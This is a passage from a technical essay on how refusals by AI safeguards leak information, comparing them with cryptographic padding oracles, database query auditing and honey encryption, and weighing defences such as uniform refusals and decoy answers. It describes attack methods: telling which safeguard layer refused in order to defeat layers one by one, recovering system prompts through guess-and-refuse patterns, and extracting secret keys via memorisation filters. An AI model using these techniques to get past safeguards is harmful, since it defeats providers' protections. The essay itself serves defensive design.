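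The remedy, which was already in the TLS 1.0 standard of 1999, was for the server to carry on as if nothing had happened. In the version that TLS 1.2 recommends, it works like this:

1. The server generates a random secret before it decrypts anything.
2. It decrypts the client's message and checks the format.
3. If the format is right, it uses the decrypted secret. If not, it uses the random one and sends no error.
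4. Each side then proves that it has the right keys by sending a "Finished" message computed from them.

If the format was wrong, the server derives its keys from a random secret, and if it was right, from the decryption of an altered message. The attacker has neither value and so can't derive the same keys. In both cases, the server breaks off at the last step with the same error.

TLS hid the reason for the failure only where programmers got every detail right, and the connection still visibly failed. In 2017, nineteen years after Bleichenbacher's attack, Böck, Somorovsky and Young announced the ROBOT attack, which worked on servers that still revealed whether a message's padding was valid. Some of these servers reset the connection for one kind of message and let it time out for another, and some sent an extra alert. TLS 1.3 dropped RSA key exchange in 2018.

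ML-KEM goes further. The US standards institute NIST published it in 2024 as FIPS 203, a method for two parties to agree on a key that should withstand quantum computers. The sender picks a random 32-byte message $m$ and computes

$$(K, r) = G\big(m \,\|\, H(pk)\big), \qquad c = \mathrm{Enc}(pk, m; r)$$

Here $pk$ is the receiver's public key, $K$ is the shared key, $G$ and $H$ are hash functions (which turn any input into a random-looking output of fixed length), and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The sender transmits only the ciphertext $c$. The sender computes the encryption randomness, $r$, from $m$ instead of generating it fresh as usual, so anyone who knows $m$ can reproduce $c$ exactly.

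The receiver uses this to check the ciphertext. They decrypt $c$ to get a message $m'$, compute $K'$ and $r'$ from it in the same way, and encrypt $m'$ again. If the result equals $c$, they return $K'$. If it doesn't, someone has altered the ciphertext or made it incorrectly, and they return

$$\bar{K} = J(z \,\|\, c)$$

where $J$ is another hash function and $z$ is a random 32-byte secret stored with the private key. Cryptographers call this implicit rejection, because the function returns a key either way and never an error.

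Each input to $\bar{K}$ prevents a particular leak. Without $z$, an attacker could compute $J(c)$ and recognise a rejection. Without $c$, all rejected ciphertexts would produce the same key. If the receiver instead picked a new random key each time, an attacker who could tell whether sending the same ciphertext twice gave the same key would detect the rejection, because a valid ciphertext always gives the same key. A provider relies on the same idea when it stores its random decision for each request so that repeating the request reveals nothing new. FIPS 203 also requires an implementation to destroy the result of the ciphertext comparison and forbids returning it in any form.

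Implicit rejection hides the refusal itself because a valid key is also the output of a hash function. To someone who doesn't know $m$, both $K'$ and $\bar{K}$ look like 256 random bits. In theory $\delta$ isn't zero, but as far as anyone knows, no feasible computation can exploit the difference.

### Why text gives less cover

Any random-looking string can stand in for a key, because a key has no meaning. If the system returned a random string instead of a text answer, the refusal would be obvious to anyone who read it. To hide a refusal in text, the system has to return something harmless that reads like an answer to that particular question, and the attacker may know enough about the subject to check it.

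Honest users also encounter refusals much more often than rejected ciphertexts. An honest sender's ciphertext almost never fails ML-KEM's check unless it is damaged in transit. If it does fail, the two sides get different keys, the connection breaks and they start again. Safeguard classifiers make far more mistakes, and Anthropic warns developers that harmless work can trigger four of its five named categories of refusal. A user who received a convincing false answer instead of a refusal would have no similar sign that something had gone wrong.

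Falling back to a less capable model comes closest to hiding a refusal in ordinary text, because that model writes a real reply. If the provider removed the labels, the response to a flagged request would look like a normal answer. Users might still detect the substitute from its style, its mistakes or the extra delay. Anthropic doesn't attempt this, and promises in its documentation that fallbacks are visible.

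### What current services return

None of the large services returns uniform refusals, and most deliberately disclose the reason. Anthropic's named categories are "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing models), "reasoning_extraction" and "general_harms", which covers the rest of the usage policy. If a refusal fits none of them, both the category and the explanation are null. After a fallback, the response also includes a usage record of every attempt.

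The same model can give a slightly different refusal through another company's cloud. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* includes a sample refusal from Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, which has the same stop reason and category as Anthropic's but a differently worded explanation. It also contains a token that gives the developer a discount for retrying the request on another model within five minutes. The token is null if the original request didn't read from the cache. An attacker can use whichever host reveals more, so a provider that wanted uniform refusals would need all its hosts to return the same ones.

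OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the error code "cyber_policy" can have two causes. For most organisations, it means that OpenAI has temporarily suspended their access because suspicious activity passed a threshold. For organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement for customers who don't want OpenAI to keep their data, it can also mean that a single request looked suspicious. These organisations can't tell from the code alone whether their latest request caused the error, but they can test this by sending a harmless request next. If that one succeeds, the earlier error was about the content. Refusals therefore have to look the same over a whole series of requests. ML-KEM achieves this by always returning the same key for the same ciphertext.

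Another OpenAI error code is vague, but the message sent with it can reveal why a prompt was refused. OpenAI's reference page *Cancel a response* lists 18 error codes, most of them for technical problems such as an image that is too large. One is "invalid_prompt", which sounds like a formatting mistake. In *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a complete error with this code. Its type was "invalid_request_error", but in the accompanying message OpenAI said it had flagged the prompt as a possible violation of its usage policy, without naming a category.

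Researchers outside Google have recorded how its Gemini models report blocked requests. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested whether AI agents in a simulated company would carry out requests that the person asking had no right to make. Across 13,500 runs of 12 models, the vendors' own filters ended ten. Four of these were on two Gemini models, and each time the reply was a fixed sentence stating that the request "was blocked by Gemini's filters". The other six were on two Claude models, with the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber". No OpenAI run in the final count was blocked, but Zhao and Lin quote OpenAI's error message, which mentions a "possible cybersecurity risk".

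Eight of the ten blocks occurred on the same task, so they are weak evidence of how often the filters act. But each vendor's refusal is recognisable, and its wording would reveal which vendor's model was running behind an application that didn't disclose it. Zhao and Lin reached all three vendors' models through an interface in Anthropic's format, which may have changed or dropped some fields. In 2025, Google's documentation described more detail, including a block reason for rejected prompts and a probability rating for each type of harm.

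| Service | Form of the block | Category | Explanation | Fallback notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200, stop reason "refusal" | One of five, or null | A sentence, or null | Both models and the category |
| AWS, for Claude Fable 5 | Stop reason "refusal" | Same field as Anthropic's | A sentence, worded differently | Token for a cheaper retry |
| OpenAI | Error code, or an answer marked "content_filter" | Only in some codes, such as "cyber_policy" | A sentence with the error | None |
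| Microsoft | 400 error, or finish reason "content_filter" | Yes, with a severity | Error message | None |
| Gemini, as recorded by Zhao and Lin | Fixed reply | None | The reply itself | None |

### What developers and attackers get from each field

Developers use the status code and stop reason to decide whether to retry a request. An overloaded server may accept the same request a minute later, whereas a refused request will probably fail again on the same model. If a provider returned the same error for both, legitimate applications would automatically resend refused requests, and their traffic would begin to look like an automated attack. Attackers use the same distinction to discard failures unrelated to the safeguards. Even the current labels can mislead developers, because Anthropic reports refusals as successes and monitoring that counts only errors misses them. The company advises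 developers to record refusals separately.

The refusal category helps a developer choose what to do next. Anthropic recommends a fallback model for some categories but not for "reasoning_extraction", where the developer should change the prompt instead. The prompt that caused the refusal may be part of the application rather than something the user typed, so without the category a developer could spend a long time looking for it.

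An attacker usually knows what they asked about and can predict the refusal's category. Suppose they disguise requests about hacking, and nine in ten refusals are labeled "cyber" and the rest "general_harms". The category then carries 0.47 bits per refusal about how the classifier understood the request. This may help the attacker judge a disguise, but they can't tell from it whether the next attempt will succeed.

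A severity level is probably more useful to an attacker than a category. Microsoft's error gives each category a rating such as "medium". Two blocked requests can have different ratings, so an attacker can see that one wording came closer to passing than another. A developer adjusting a filter's threshold needs the rating, but could read it in a log that end users never see.

Explanations mostly repeat the category in words. Anthropic tells developers to display the text but not to write programs that depend on it, because the wording may change. Changing the wording stops an attacker from matching an exact sentence, but it doesn't hide the reason for the refusal if every version still mentions cyber harm.

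Anthropic could not hide the reason for a refusal just by deleting the category and explanation, because billing and the choice of fallback also depend on the category. It charges for early refusals in only three categories, so users could tell those from the rest by their bills. To hide the reason completely, Anthropic would have to charge for all early refusals or none, and treat them all alike afterwards. Charging for all would make more honest users pay for false alarms, while charging for none would remove a charge that attackers now pay.

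Sometimes a service makes its refusals look almost the same by accident. When a classifier stops an answer partway and the developer isn't streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text before the fallback model answers. The response then looks as if the first model had declined immediately, except that the usage record still includes the tokens from the dropped text.

### Why the layer matters

A request for forbidden information may have to get past a classifier and then past the model's own training to refuse. Suppose an attacker can combine any disguise aimed at the classifier with any disguise aimed at the model, and one in 100 of each kind works. If refusals show which layer produced them, the attacker can try disguises on the classifier until the refusal comes from the model instead, which takes about 100 attempts. They can then keep that disguise and try others on the model, which takes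 about 100 more, for a total of about 200.

If the two refusals look the same, the attacker can't tell when only one disguise has worked. They see a difference only when both work together, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. With a third layer of the same strength, the attacker would need 300 attempts if the refusals differed and 1,000,000 if they looked the same. The padding attack likewise solved a block one byte at a time, so the attempts needed for each byte added up rather than multiplied. In 2025, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, made the general point that layered safeguards are weaker if an attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, because the attacker can then defeat the layers separately.

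The real benefit is probably smaller than these figures, which hold only if the layers fail independently. If disguises that fool the classifier also tend to fool the model, the attacker may succeed much more often than once in 10,000 attempts. If the same disguises always fool both, hiding which layer refused gains nothing. Disguises may also interfere with each other, and then even an attacker who can see which layer refused can't defeat the layers one at a time. Hiding the layer helps most when the safeguards have different weaknesses, which is also when having several of them is most worthwhile.

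Current services make little effort to hide the source of a refusal. In OpenAI's response format, a refusal written by the model can have its own content type, while an answer cut short by a filter has the reason "content_filter". Removing these labels would help, but attackers may not need them. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) identified the source of a refusal from HTTP signals, wording and timing, without any prior knowledge of the system. They distinguished blocks by a guardrail (a filter around the model) from the model's own refusals with an average F1 score of 98% on previously unseen prompts. F1 combines the share of guardrail blocks that the method detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

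If that score corresponds to an error rate of about 2%, $\delta$ is at least 0.96, close to its maximum of 1. In the example above, 100 attempts would contain one real change from classifier to model and about two misreadings. If the errors were independent, an attacker could repeat those three requests to find out which change was real, and the concealment would bring the provider almost no benefit.

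Hackett and Garraghan also identified which kinds of content a guardrail was built to block. Deleting the category from a refusal can't fully prevent this, because an attacker can try different topics and see which ones the guardrail blocks.

### Building a uniform refusal

The simplest design returns one fixed sentence for every refusal. The classifiers can do this easily, but the provider needs another program to recognise and replace the model's own refusals. That program will miss some, and many replies are partly a refusal and partly an answer. Replacing the whole reply removes the part that is useful to the user, while leaving it alone lets an attacker know that it came from the model rather than a classifier.

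Alternatively, the model could write all the refusals, with an instruction to decline whenever a classifier flags the request. The wording would then vary naturally, but a model told to decline may phrase its refusals slightly differently than when it declines on its own. The provider would also have to pay to run the model on requests that a cheaper filter had already rejected, and make sure that the model never mentions the instruction.

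In both designs, the system must hold back the answer until every check finishes, because a reply that stops halfway shows that the prompt passed the first check. DoubtProbe's buffer and OpenAI's delayed streaming both do this, but the delay itself leaks information unless other requests wait just as long. According to an earlier version of an OpenAI help page, an account with many recent risky requests could temporarily have extra checks on every request, including those unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. During that period, a user would learn more about the account from a delay than about any one request.

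Hiding which layer refused a request also makes safeguards harder to evaluate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a guardrail are really its own. Two of the guardrails it covers read only text, so if the system refuses a request because of its image, the refusal came from the model. A company that buys a guardrail and sees only uniform refusals could be paying for a filter that does almost nothing, and it would need a private record of which layer acted to find out.

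The provider can keep that record without putting it in the reply. Each refusal would have a random-looking request number that reveals nothing by itself, and the provider's logs would connect it to the layer, category and severity. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* already asks users whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to contact support with the request ID, if they have one. Support staff could then look up the reason, but they would have to avoid disclosing it, or attackers could get the same information by contacting support.

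An application developer can take a similar approach today. The provider's detailed refusal goes to the developer's server, and the developer can show every end user the same message and keep the category in a private log. This stops an attacker who uses the application, but not one who opens a developer account. The provider could therefore give detailed reasons only to customers it has vetted.

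Some researchers would let the guardrail decide how much to reveal. In *FORK* (2026), a guardrail improves by reviewing its past encounters with attackers. The review instructions list its goals as stopping attacks, keeping honest work possible, helping users recover safely after a rejection and limiting disclosure. Rejecting requests broadly doesn't count as success, and even after a successful defence, the review must cover what the guardrail disclosed. A guardrail trained this way could give an honest user a useful hint where a fixed refusal message would give none, but its refusals would vary, and an attacker could study the differences.

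## When the decision to refuse depends on a secret

Even if every refusal looked the same, a system could still leak a secret through when it refuses. This happens if the system checks the secret first and refuses only when a truthful answer would reveal it. Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed, and their examples are small enough to check by hand.

### Three salaries

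A company's database contains the salaries of three employees. It answers questions about groups, but must never let anyone work out what one person earns. An analyst asks for the largest of the three salaries, and the database returns 9. The analyst then asks for the largest of the first two.

If the true answer is also 9, the system can safely give it, because the analyst learns that one of the first two employees earns 9 but not which one. If the true answer is lower, say 7, giving it would reveal that the third employee earns 9, since neither of the first two does. A system that refuses only when an answer would expose someone's salary therefore refuses only in the second case. An analyst who knows this rule can conclude from the refusal that the third salary is 9.

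Shmatikov's university lecture *Query Auditing* gives two more examples, which he credits to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In one, the system reveals that three numbers add up to 15 and then refuses to give the largest. Giving the largest would reveal everyone's number only if all three were 5, so the refusal reveals that they are.

In the other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the system must prevent anyone from learning any of them to within about one unit. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, which implies that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two must be close to 0 and the third just under 50. Reporting the second sum would have been harmless on its own, but the system didn't account for what its earlier refusal had revealed.

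### Refusing without looking

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to prevent this. They call the program that decides whether to answer an auditor. An auditor is simulatable if someone who saw only the questions and the earlier replies could make the same decisions. Write $q_1, \dots, q_t$ for the questions so far, $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$ for the earlier replies and $X$ for the secret data. The condition is then

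$$P(\text{refuse} \mid q_1, \dots, q_t, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, X) = P(\text{refuse} \mid q_1, \dots, q_t, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

A simulatable refusal leaks zero bits about $X$ because the asker already knows everything on the right-hand side and could have predicted the refusal. The condition covers only the decision to refuse, so any answers the system gives still reveal information.

To prevent the leak in the salary example, the auditor considers every set of salaries that fits the earlier replies, and refuses if answering would expose someone in at least one of them. After the first answer, the third employee might be the only one who earns 9. The auditor therefore refuses the second question whatever the real salaries are, and the analyst still knows only that the largest is 9.

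There are infinitely many possible sets of salaries, but for questions about the largest value, the auditor needs to try at most $2k+1$ cases, where $k$ is the number of different earlier answers. Only the new answer's position relative to the earlier ones matters, and it can either equal one of them or fall into one of the $k+1$ gaps below, between, and above them.

Shmatikov describes a test for each case. An employee can't earn more than the smallest answer to any question that included them, so that answer is their ceiling. If only one member of a group has a ceiling as high as the group's answer, that person must earn that amount. For example, if the answer is 9 for all three employees and 7 for the first two, the ceilings are 7, 7 and 9, so the third employee must earn 9.

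The drawback is that the system refuses some questions needlessly. If the three salaries are random and all different, the third is the largest one time in three, so two out of three refusals withhold an answer that would have exposed nobody. In a company of 100 people, an analyst might ask for the largest salary overall and then for the largest with one person left out. The second answer would expose that person only one time in a hundred, but the system has to refuse every time.

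The order of the questions also matters. If the analyst starts by asking about the first two employees, the system can answer, but it must then refuse to give the largest of all three.

For sums of numbers that could have any value, simulatable refusal doesn't require the auditor to refuse any extra questions, because the auditor can tell from the questions alone whether an answer would reveal a secret. For example, anyone who knows the total of three salaries and the total of the first two can subtract to find the third, whatever the amounts are.

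Sums of yes-or-no data are much harder. Suppose the database records whether each employee belongs to a union, and an analyst asks how many people in a group are members. If everyone is, the answer reveals each person's membership. An auditor that has to rule out every possible exposure would refuse even the first such question. Shmatikov takes this as a reason to check the actual values, but if an auditor bases its refusals on those values, the refusals leak information about them.

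A designer could instead tolerate a very small risk. If each of 100 employees is independently as likely to belong as not, the chance that all of them do is $2^{-100}$. An auditor that estimates this risk without using the real records can answer the question and remain simulatable.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another repair, in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and accounts for it in later decisions. This would help in the example with numbers between 0 and 100, because after the first refusal the auditor would know that the next answer, combined with that refusal, would reveal the secret. In the salary example, the first refusal is already the breach, so the auditor would have to consider what a refusal would reveal before refusing.

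### Refusing or lying

A database can protect a secret by refusing to answer or by giving a false answer. The field of controlled query evaluation compares these two methods. A program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it, and withholds or changes any answer that would reveal a secret. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusal in 1983, and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian studied lying in 1995. Biskup and Bonatti compared the methods in 2001 and published a combination of the two in 2004.

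*Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, by Biskup and Weibert, uses the example of a database of job applicants. The database must not reveal that an applicant has cancer, but it may reveal that an applicant doesn't. A censor keeps a log of what the user has learned. For each new question, it works out what the user could infer from a "yes" and from a "no".

When an employer asks a database whether an applicant has cancer, only a "yes" would expose a secret. If the database's censor refused only in that case, the employer could infer "yes" from the refusal, so the censor has to refuse for healthy applicants too. If one applicant in 100 has cancer, 99 of every 100 refusals withhold a harmless answer, and healthy applicants can't rely on the database to show that they don't have cancer.

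A censor that lies can say "no" to every employer who asks about cancer, but this can fail when a question combines secrets. Suppose that AIDS is also a secret, and the employer first asks whether the applicant, who has cancer, has cancer or AIDS. The censor can truthfully say "yes" without revealing which. The employer then asks about cancer. A "yes" would reveal the cancer, while a "no" would imply AIDS, which the censor must also never reveal. A user who knew the rules would therefore realise that one of the answers was a lie.

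To avoid this trap, the lying censor has to deny from the start that the applicant has either illness. In general, it must protect every statement of the form "at least one of these secrets is true", as well as the secrets themselves. A refusing censor doesn't have this problem, because it can answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second.

The combined method lies when one of the two answers is safe and refuses when neither is:

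| Answers that would expose a secret | Refusing censor | Lying censor | Combined censor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Only "yes" | Refuses | Says "no" | Says "no" |
| Only "no" | Refuses | Says "yes" | Says "yes" |
| Both | Refuses | Has no safe reply | Refuses |

The combined censor can truthfully answer that the applicant has cancer or AIDS because it can still refuse the next question. It also truthfully answers "no" for healthy applicants, where a refusing censor would refuse. Its refusals depend only on the question and the log, so they are simulatable, as the refusing censor's are.

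The gain is smaller if the user knows how the censor works. An employer who knows that every applicant gets a "no" learns nothing from it. In the salary example, a combined censor would always say that the largest of the first two salaries is 9, which would be true two times in three. An analyst who knows this would learn no more from the answer than from a refusal, while one who doesn't would sometimes believe something false. Biskup and Weibert point out that doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication, which favours refusal.

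Biskup and Weibert's paper is mainly about databases with missing records, where the truthful reply may be "I don't know". If the censor refuses only when the database has the answer, a refusal reveals that the record exists, which can itself be harmful. An "I don't know" may also reveal information. They call a censor safe if, for each secret, some other database in which that secret is false or unknown would have given the user exactly the same replies. They found that a safe censor needs three additional kinds of refusal, and proved that no safe censor of this type can use fewer.

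A more recent approach is to answer truthfully for as long as possible, which *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) calls the "longest honeymoon". Suppose a policy lets a system reveal either that an employee works abroad or that she works in intelligence, but not both. The system confirms whichever fact the user asks about first and then hides the other, whereas many earlier methods decide in advance which to hide. It hides a fact by replying as if the data didn't support it, and never asserts anything that the data doesn't support.

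The researchers assume that an attacker knows the general rules of the subject, the list of possible secrets and the algorithm, but not the data. They also treat several users as one, to guard against users who pool their answers. For yes-or-no questions in the simple logical language they studied, the system can run as ordinary database queries. Questions that ask for a list of results are intractable in general.

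A database censor can calculate what follows logically from each answer, but nobody can list everything a user might infer from a paragraph of text, so a language model has no comparable log. The guarantees of controlled query evaluation therefore don't apply to language models, even though their refusals can also reveal a secret.

### Filters that reveal training text

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, so some providers add a filter to block them. The filter has to compare the model's output with the training data, which makes its decisions depend on a secret.

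In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues studied a filter that checks each new token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of a certain length from the training data, the filter replaces it with the most likely token that would not. The user sees no refusal, but can notice that the model does not output a particular passage.

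If the model writes the passage, a strict filter guarantees that it wasn't in the training data. Failure to write the passage is weaker evidence that it was in the data, because other words may just have been more likely. But an attacker can choose a context in which the passage is almost the only sensible continuation. If the model still doesn't write it, the filter is probably the reason.

The researchers tested this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that had such a filter. They sampled changes made over the years to tqdm, a popular open-source project, and checked whether Copilot could write the new code with the filter on. It could for every change after October 2021, so none of that code was in the training data. They concluded that GitHub had last collected data around that month. The test also marked some earlier changes as absent from the training data, probably by mistake. Copilot's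 training data was already public, so the experiment carried little risk.

A second experiment simulated a more serious leak. The researchers built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models, and added 1,000 secret OpenSSH keys to the filter's list of blocked text. These keys let their owners log in to remote computers. The models had never seen the keys, so any leak had to come from the filter. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using an average of roughly 340,000 queries per key.

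As in the padding attack, the attacker could confirm a small piece at a time, extending the known beginning of a 512-character key one token at a time. The test for whether a candidate token came next was correct more than 99.9% of the time. Each query yielded only about a hundredth of a bit of information on average.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent this leak. It adds noise during training so that no single example has much effect on the resulting model. But the filter is outside the model, and its decision can change completely when one passage is added to or removed from the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argue that a privacy guarantee has to cover the whole system.

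A filter that blocks exactly the text in the training data can't be simulatable. For private keys, a provider could block anything that looks like a key, whether or not it appears in the data. This would also stop the model from making up a sample key for a programming tutorial, which seems a small loss. The same approach wouldn't work for copied code, because a coding assistant can't refuse to write code. For code, the provider can instead remove secrets from both the training data and the filter's list, so that the filter reveals only which public text the model learned from.

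A filter can also reveal what other users have sent. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that, like Blacklight, compares each image with the earlier queries of all users. They submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then acted as an attacker and submitted the same images again along with 1,000 new ones. The detector rejected every repeated image and no new ones, so the attacker could tell whether someone had already uploaded a particular image. Keeping a separate history for each account would prevent this, but it would also let an attacker evade the detector by spreading similar queries over many accounts.

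The researchers suggest, but didn't test, rejecting an image only after a random number of similar queries. Suppose the system picks a number from 1 to 10 for each image, and an attacker keeps uploading the same image until the system rejects it. If someone else had uploaded it once before, the rejection would come one query sooner. The attacker would then have at most a 55% chance of correctly guessing whether that earlier upload had happened, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The drawback is that someone searching for ways past the classifier could make up to ten similar queries before the first rejection.

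### Removed knowledge and hidden instructions

Developers sometimes train a model to lose particular knowledge, such as dangerous technical details or copyrighted text. If the model then refuses questions about what it lost but says "I don't know" about things it never learned, its refusals reveal what was removed. For example, if a developer had removed knowledge about ten substances, an attacker with a list of 1,000 that included them could identify the ten by asking about each substance once. The attacker would then know which substances to look up elsewhere, even though the replies wouldn't include the removed details.

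Biskup and Weibert found much the same problem in databases with missing records. The model could answer "I don't know" in both cases, but that would hide the removal only of obscure facts. If a model answers other questions about a field well but responds "I don't know" when asked about one of the field's best-known substances, the gap is suspicious. A decoy answer might hide the gap, but it could mislead an honest user.

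A safer rule is to refuse a whole kind of question, such as how to make any substance in a certain class. The model would then refuse questions about removed substances, harmless ones and invented ones alike. The attacker would learn which class the developer had chosen, but not which substances in it were the reason for the rule. This again prevents students and other honest users from getting harmless answers about that class.

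Hidden instructions leak in a similar way. Suppose a user asks whether a certain phrase is in the system prompt. If the model says "no" to wrong guesses and refuses to comment on right ones, each refusal confirms a guess. The user could then recover the prompt word by word. With 1,000 plausible candidates for each word, a 200-word prompt would take at most 200,000 guesses.

A filter that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt has the same weakness as a filter for memorised text. If the model will repeat any sentence except those in the prompt, its failure to repeat a sentence suggests that the prompt contains it. The filter may still be worth having because it prevents accidental disclosure, but it can't keep the prompt secret from someone who tests many guesses. Developers should therefore keep passwords and confidential facts out of the prompt.

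### Deciding by the kind of question

The most reliable way to keep a refusal from depending on a secret is to have a program without access to the secret decide whether to refuse. A classifier that reads the user's request but not the system prompt can't treat right and wrong guesses about the secret differently. The main model can, because it needs the system prompt to do its work, and so can a classifier that checks the model's answer. A provider can still use these later checks to catch mistakes, but should expect their refusals to leak some information about the secret.

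This protects the system prompt but not the classifier. The classifier's refusals would be fully simulatable only if users could predict every decision, so the provider would have to publish it. Publishing the rules is harmless in the salary example because the secret is in the data. But an attacker facing a safeguard classifier wants to find the boundary between allowed and refused inputs, and could search a published copy without querying the provider. Simulatable refusal therefore protects fixed secrets but does little to stop a search for wordings that get through.

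For a fixed secret, the system should decide whether to refuse based on the kind of question, never on whether the guess is right. If a shop's AI assistant has a confidential discount limit of 15%, it should give the same refusal to a user who asks whether the limit is 15% as to one who asks whether it is 90%. It should refuse the second question instead of truthfully answering "no", because a user who can rule out wrong limits will eventually find the right one.

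## Decoy answers in place of refusals

Even with simulatable refusals, someone searching for a wording that gets past a safeguard can tell which attempts failed. A decoy answer makes this harder because a failed attempt also looks like a success.

A reply is a decoy if it meets three conditions. It must be harmless, so the attacker can't use anything in it. The attacker's automated judge must classify it as a success. And the system must send it only after detecting misuse, because otherwise honest users would get false answers too.

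Some similar replies meet only part of this definition. A vague answer is harmless, but a judge that looks for detail will score it as a failure. A deliberately degraded answer is still a real answer and may contain part of what the attacker wanted. A disclosed fallback, such as Anthropic's, is also a real answer, and it isn't presented as coming from the original model.

### Wrong passwords that seem to work

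*Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) presents a cryptographic version of this idea, with a proof, for files encrypted with weak passwords. An attacker who steals such a file can try a long list of passwords, and the right one normally stands out because the wrong ones produce gibberish. With honey encryption, a wrong password produces a plausible message instead. Implicit rejection does something similar, but for keys, which look random anyway, rather than for meaningful messages.

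Suppose the message is a person's blood type, and 45% of people have type O, 40% type A, 11% type B and 4% type AB. The designer divides the numbers from 0 to 99 in those proportions, so O gets 0 to 44, A gets 45 to 84, B gets 85 to 95, and AB gets 96 to 99. To encrypt type B, the program picks one of B's eleven numbers at random and encrypts it with the password. Decrypting with a wrong password gives an effectively random number from 0 to 99, which always stands for a blood type. An attacker who tries 1,000 passwords gets about 450 Os, 400 As, 110 Bs and 40 ABs, which they could have predicted from the percentages without stealing the encrypted file.

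If the message is hard to guess, such as a card number, the same attacker gets 1,000 plausible numbers and can't tell which is right. Juels and Ristenpart proved that even an attacker with unlimited computing power is then only slightly more likely to pick the right message than to guess the password in one try.

The proof requires the designer to know how likely each message is. If the designer treated all 16-digit numbers as possible card numbers, the attacker could immediately discard about 900 of the 1,000 results. The last digit of a card number is a check on the others, and nine out of ten random numbers fail that check.

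Extending the proof to language models would require listing all the possible answers to a dangerous question with their probabilities, which nobody can do. A more basic obstacle is that instructions drawn from the distribution of correct instructions would be correct, and therefore harmful, whereas a card number drawn from the right distribution is harmless because it is almost certainly not the victim's. A decoy for a language model therefore has to differ from a real answer in the property that the attacker cares about. An attacker with enough expertise can always find that difference, so decoys can only make it harder to find.

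### Poisoned predictions

Researchers first used false answers from AI models to protect image classifiers against copying. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) proposed altering the probabilities that a classifier returns, within a fixed limit, to push the copier's training as far as possible from the right direction.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) describes a defense that alters only the answers to suspicious queries. People copying a model often lack its original training data and send other pictures instead, so the defense gives normal predictions for the kind of picture the model was built for and misleading ones for unfamiliar pictures. This is closer to a decoy because honest users mostly get correct answers.

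Both defences work better because the copier can't easily check the answers. A competitor who could cheaply label thousands of pictures would have less reason to copy the classifier. A copier also needs most of the labels to be right, whereas someone seeking a forbidden answer from a language model may need only one good reply.

### A model of the attacker's search

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, calculated how much decoys can achieve when an attacker can properly check only a limited number of replies. In their model, an attacker's program sends many prompts and an automated judge picks out the replies that look successful. The attacker then checks up to $K$ of these candidates, where $K$ is the verification budget, for example by reading them closely, and succeeds if at least one is real.

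The result depends on three probabilities:

- $b$ is the chance that the provider's detector misses a harmful answer.
- $a$ is the chance that the attacker's judge fails to recognise a harmful answer that got through.
- $g$ is the chance that the judge accepts a decoy.

Assume the worst case for the provider, in which the model would answer every prompt harmfully if there were no detector. When the detector blocks what it catches, an attempt gives the attacker a recognised success only if the detector misses the answer and the judge doesn't. This happens with probability $b(1-a)$, so the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is

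$$P_{\text{block}} = 1 - \big(1 - b(1-a)\big)^N$$

Suppose $b = 0.05$ and $a = 0.1$. Each attempt succeeds with probability $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, so at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability about 0.99. The attacker needs to check only one candidate, because in this model the judge never mistakes a refusal for a success.

Now suppose the system sends a decoy whenever the detector catches a harmful answer, and the judge accepts 70% of decoys ($g = 0.7$). Each attempt still gives a recognised real answer with probability 0.045. It gives an accepted decoy with probability $g(1-b) = 0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.665$. The share of candidates that are real is

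$$\eta = \frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a) + g(1-b)} = \frac{0.045}{0.710} \approx 0.063$$

However many prompts the attacker sends, the chance that at least one of $K$ checked candidates is real can't exceed

$$P_{\text{decoy}} = 1 - (1-\eta)^K$$

This gives a limit of about 0.06 for one check, 0.48 for ten and 0.96 for fifty. If some prompts would have produced only harmless answers, the judge's ordinary mistakes would add more false candidates and lower the limit.

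An attacker who can check only one answer gains little by sending more prompts. Their chance of success is 4.5% after one prompt, 5.8% after two and 6.3% after five, and it barely rises after that.

Decoys give the attacker more answers to check, but they let out as many harmful answers as blocking does. With either defence, the attacker needs about 22 attempts on average to obtain one real answer that the judge accepts. With blocking, that answer is the only one to check, whereas with decoys the judge has also accepted about 15 false ones, so the attacker needs about 16 checks to find it. If each check takes an expert an hour, decoys turn one hour of work into about two working days, but if a check takes almost no time, they barely slow the attacker down.

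Soosahabi and Namsani define $K$ for a single round of the search, but attackers can run many rounds. Ten independent rounds with one check each have the same 48% limit as one round with ten checks. The limit therefore depends on how many checks the attacker can make in total.

### How realistic the numbers are

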